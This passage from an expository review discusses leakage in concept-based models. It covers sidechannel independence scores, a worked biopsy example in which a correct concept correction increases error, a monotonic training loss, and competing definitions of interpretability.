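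A more direct test is to replace the free units' values with ones that do not depend on the image, such as averages over the training set. Debot and Marra (2025) do this in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. Their sidechannel independence score is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after the replacement. If the label changes for 40 of 100 bird images, the score is 60%.

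Debot and Marra found low scores for CEMs, hybrids and similar models trained only for accuracy. Some models relied heavily on the extra channel even when the concepts were complete and the label predictor was flexible enough not to need it. Like Parisini and colleagues, they warn that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely on the extra channel in this way.

Their score can also serve as a training penalty. In a linear model that predicted whether a face was young, adding the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%, and the largest weights moved from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty hurt linear models that had to add handwritten digits, because a linear label predictor needs the extra channel to compute the sum even when the concepts are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga does not report this score for the regularised hybrid, so how much that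 model depends on its free units is unknown.

### When a correct answer does harm

Verghese and colleagues formalised the concern that a correction may act through hidden information. In October 2026, they proved that a correction can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to holding exactly. The co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, and Banerji also worked on the leakage study by Parisini and colleagues.

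Their construction fits the biopsy example. Let the grade be 1 if high and 0 if low, let the spread be 1 if the cancer has spread and 0 if not, and let the right treatment intensity be

grade + 10 × spread.

The model estimates the grade and has one free unit, which is 1 if the spread differs from the *estimated* grade and 0 if they match. The label predictor therefore has to combine the unit with the grade to recover the spread.

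Consider a patient with a high-grade tumour that has not spread, whose correct intensity is 1. The model wrongly estimates the grade as low.

| Grade given to the label predictor | Free unit | Spread it infers | Predicted intensity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model's mistake) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (clinician's correction) | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The clinician's answer is right, but it makes the model treat the cancer as having spread. If the model gets the grade wrong for 1% of patients, correcting every grade raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The free unit is still within 0.08 bits of full sufficiency.

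This shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, though Espinosa Zarlenga had not claimed they were. It is a weaker objection to the full-intervention loss, which would heavily penalise this model for its large error after correction. However, the loss does not cover cases where a person has corrected only some concepts.

Those steps matter in practice. Verghese and colleagues trained some of their CUB hybrids with the full-intervention loss, and most orders of correction still did slight harm along the way. They therefore added a second term, the monotonic loss:

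L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

The program samples how many concepts have already been corrected and which one to correct next. The loss penalises any increase in error. The gradient reaches the free units and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so training cannot reduce the penalty by distorting them.

With both terms, the share of orders containing a harmful step fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in the loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%, but concept predictions were slightly less accurate than in hybrids trained without either term. These are averages over the test photographs, so they do not show how much a correction can worsen the prediction for a single photograph.

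### Explaining the task and explaining the decision

Defenders of removal say that users of a leaking model cannot reconstruct its reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a non-leaking model's explanation is also partial and the model is much less accurate, so he struggles to see a reason to choose it.

The reply is right about the task but not about the model's decision. For example, four CelebA classes share the six values 101101, so a non-leaking model with 0-or-1 concepts gives every face with those values the same class. The concepts fully explain why the model chose its answer, because anyone with the label predictor's weights can repeat the calculation. They don't explain why a face belongs to class 182 instead of 183, but they do show that the model cannot distinguish the four classes.

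A leaking model may choose correctly among the four answers far more often, but it can give different answers for two faces with identical concept values, for no visible reason. For a birder who mainly wants the right species, the added accuracy is worth that inconsistency. A clinician who has to justify or veto a treatment may prefer a less accurate model whose limits are clear, or no concept-based model at all. Neither kind of model shows how it derived the concepts from the image.

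### Disagreements of fact and of definition

Both sides accept that CEMs leak by design, that leakage helps accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, and that some leaking models respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections fail on unfamiliar inputs, and considers the use of misleading patterns in the data a legitimate concern, though one common to all neural networks.

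They disagree about facts that can be measured, such as how often hidden information decides an answer or changes the effect of a correction in a well-trained model. They also disagree about how often developers can collect enough concepts to do without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga expects that developers rarely can, while Parisini and colleagues would have them check each task and give up on tasks that fail the check.

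The rest of the dispute is about what "interpretable" means. Espinosa Zarlenga judges models by their label accuracy, their concept accuracy, their response to corrections and the weights on their concepts. By those measures, the regularised hybrid does at least as well as the independent model. He calls most claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable because they do not define the term. That goes too far, because Parisini and colleagues give a testable definition, under which a model fails if it gives different labels to two inputs with the same concept values.

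Debot and Marra separate two meanings of interpretability that the debate often conflates. A model is *functionally* interpretable if a person can follow the calculation from the bottleneck to the label, as with a linear layer or a short rule. It is *representation* interpretable if everything that enters the calculation has a human meaning. A linear model that predicts from one unlabelled unit is interpretable only in the functional sense, and a complex network that uses only true concepts is interpretable only in the representation sense. The comparison of top-five weights mainly concerns functional interpretability, while the case for removing the extra information concerns representation interpretability.

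A design acceptable to both sides may be possible. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one extra variable to their minimal model to hold the missing information, while the penalty keeps every other variable tied to its concept. The result would be a hybrid with strictly separated parts, which is close to what localisation requires. A user could switch off the extra variable to see how much the answer depended on it. This isn't possible in a standard CEM, because each vector carries the concept and the extra information in the same 16 numbers.
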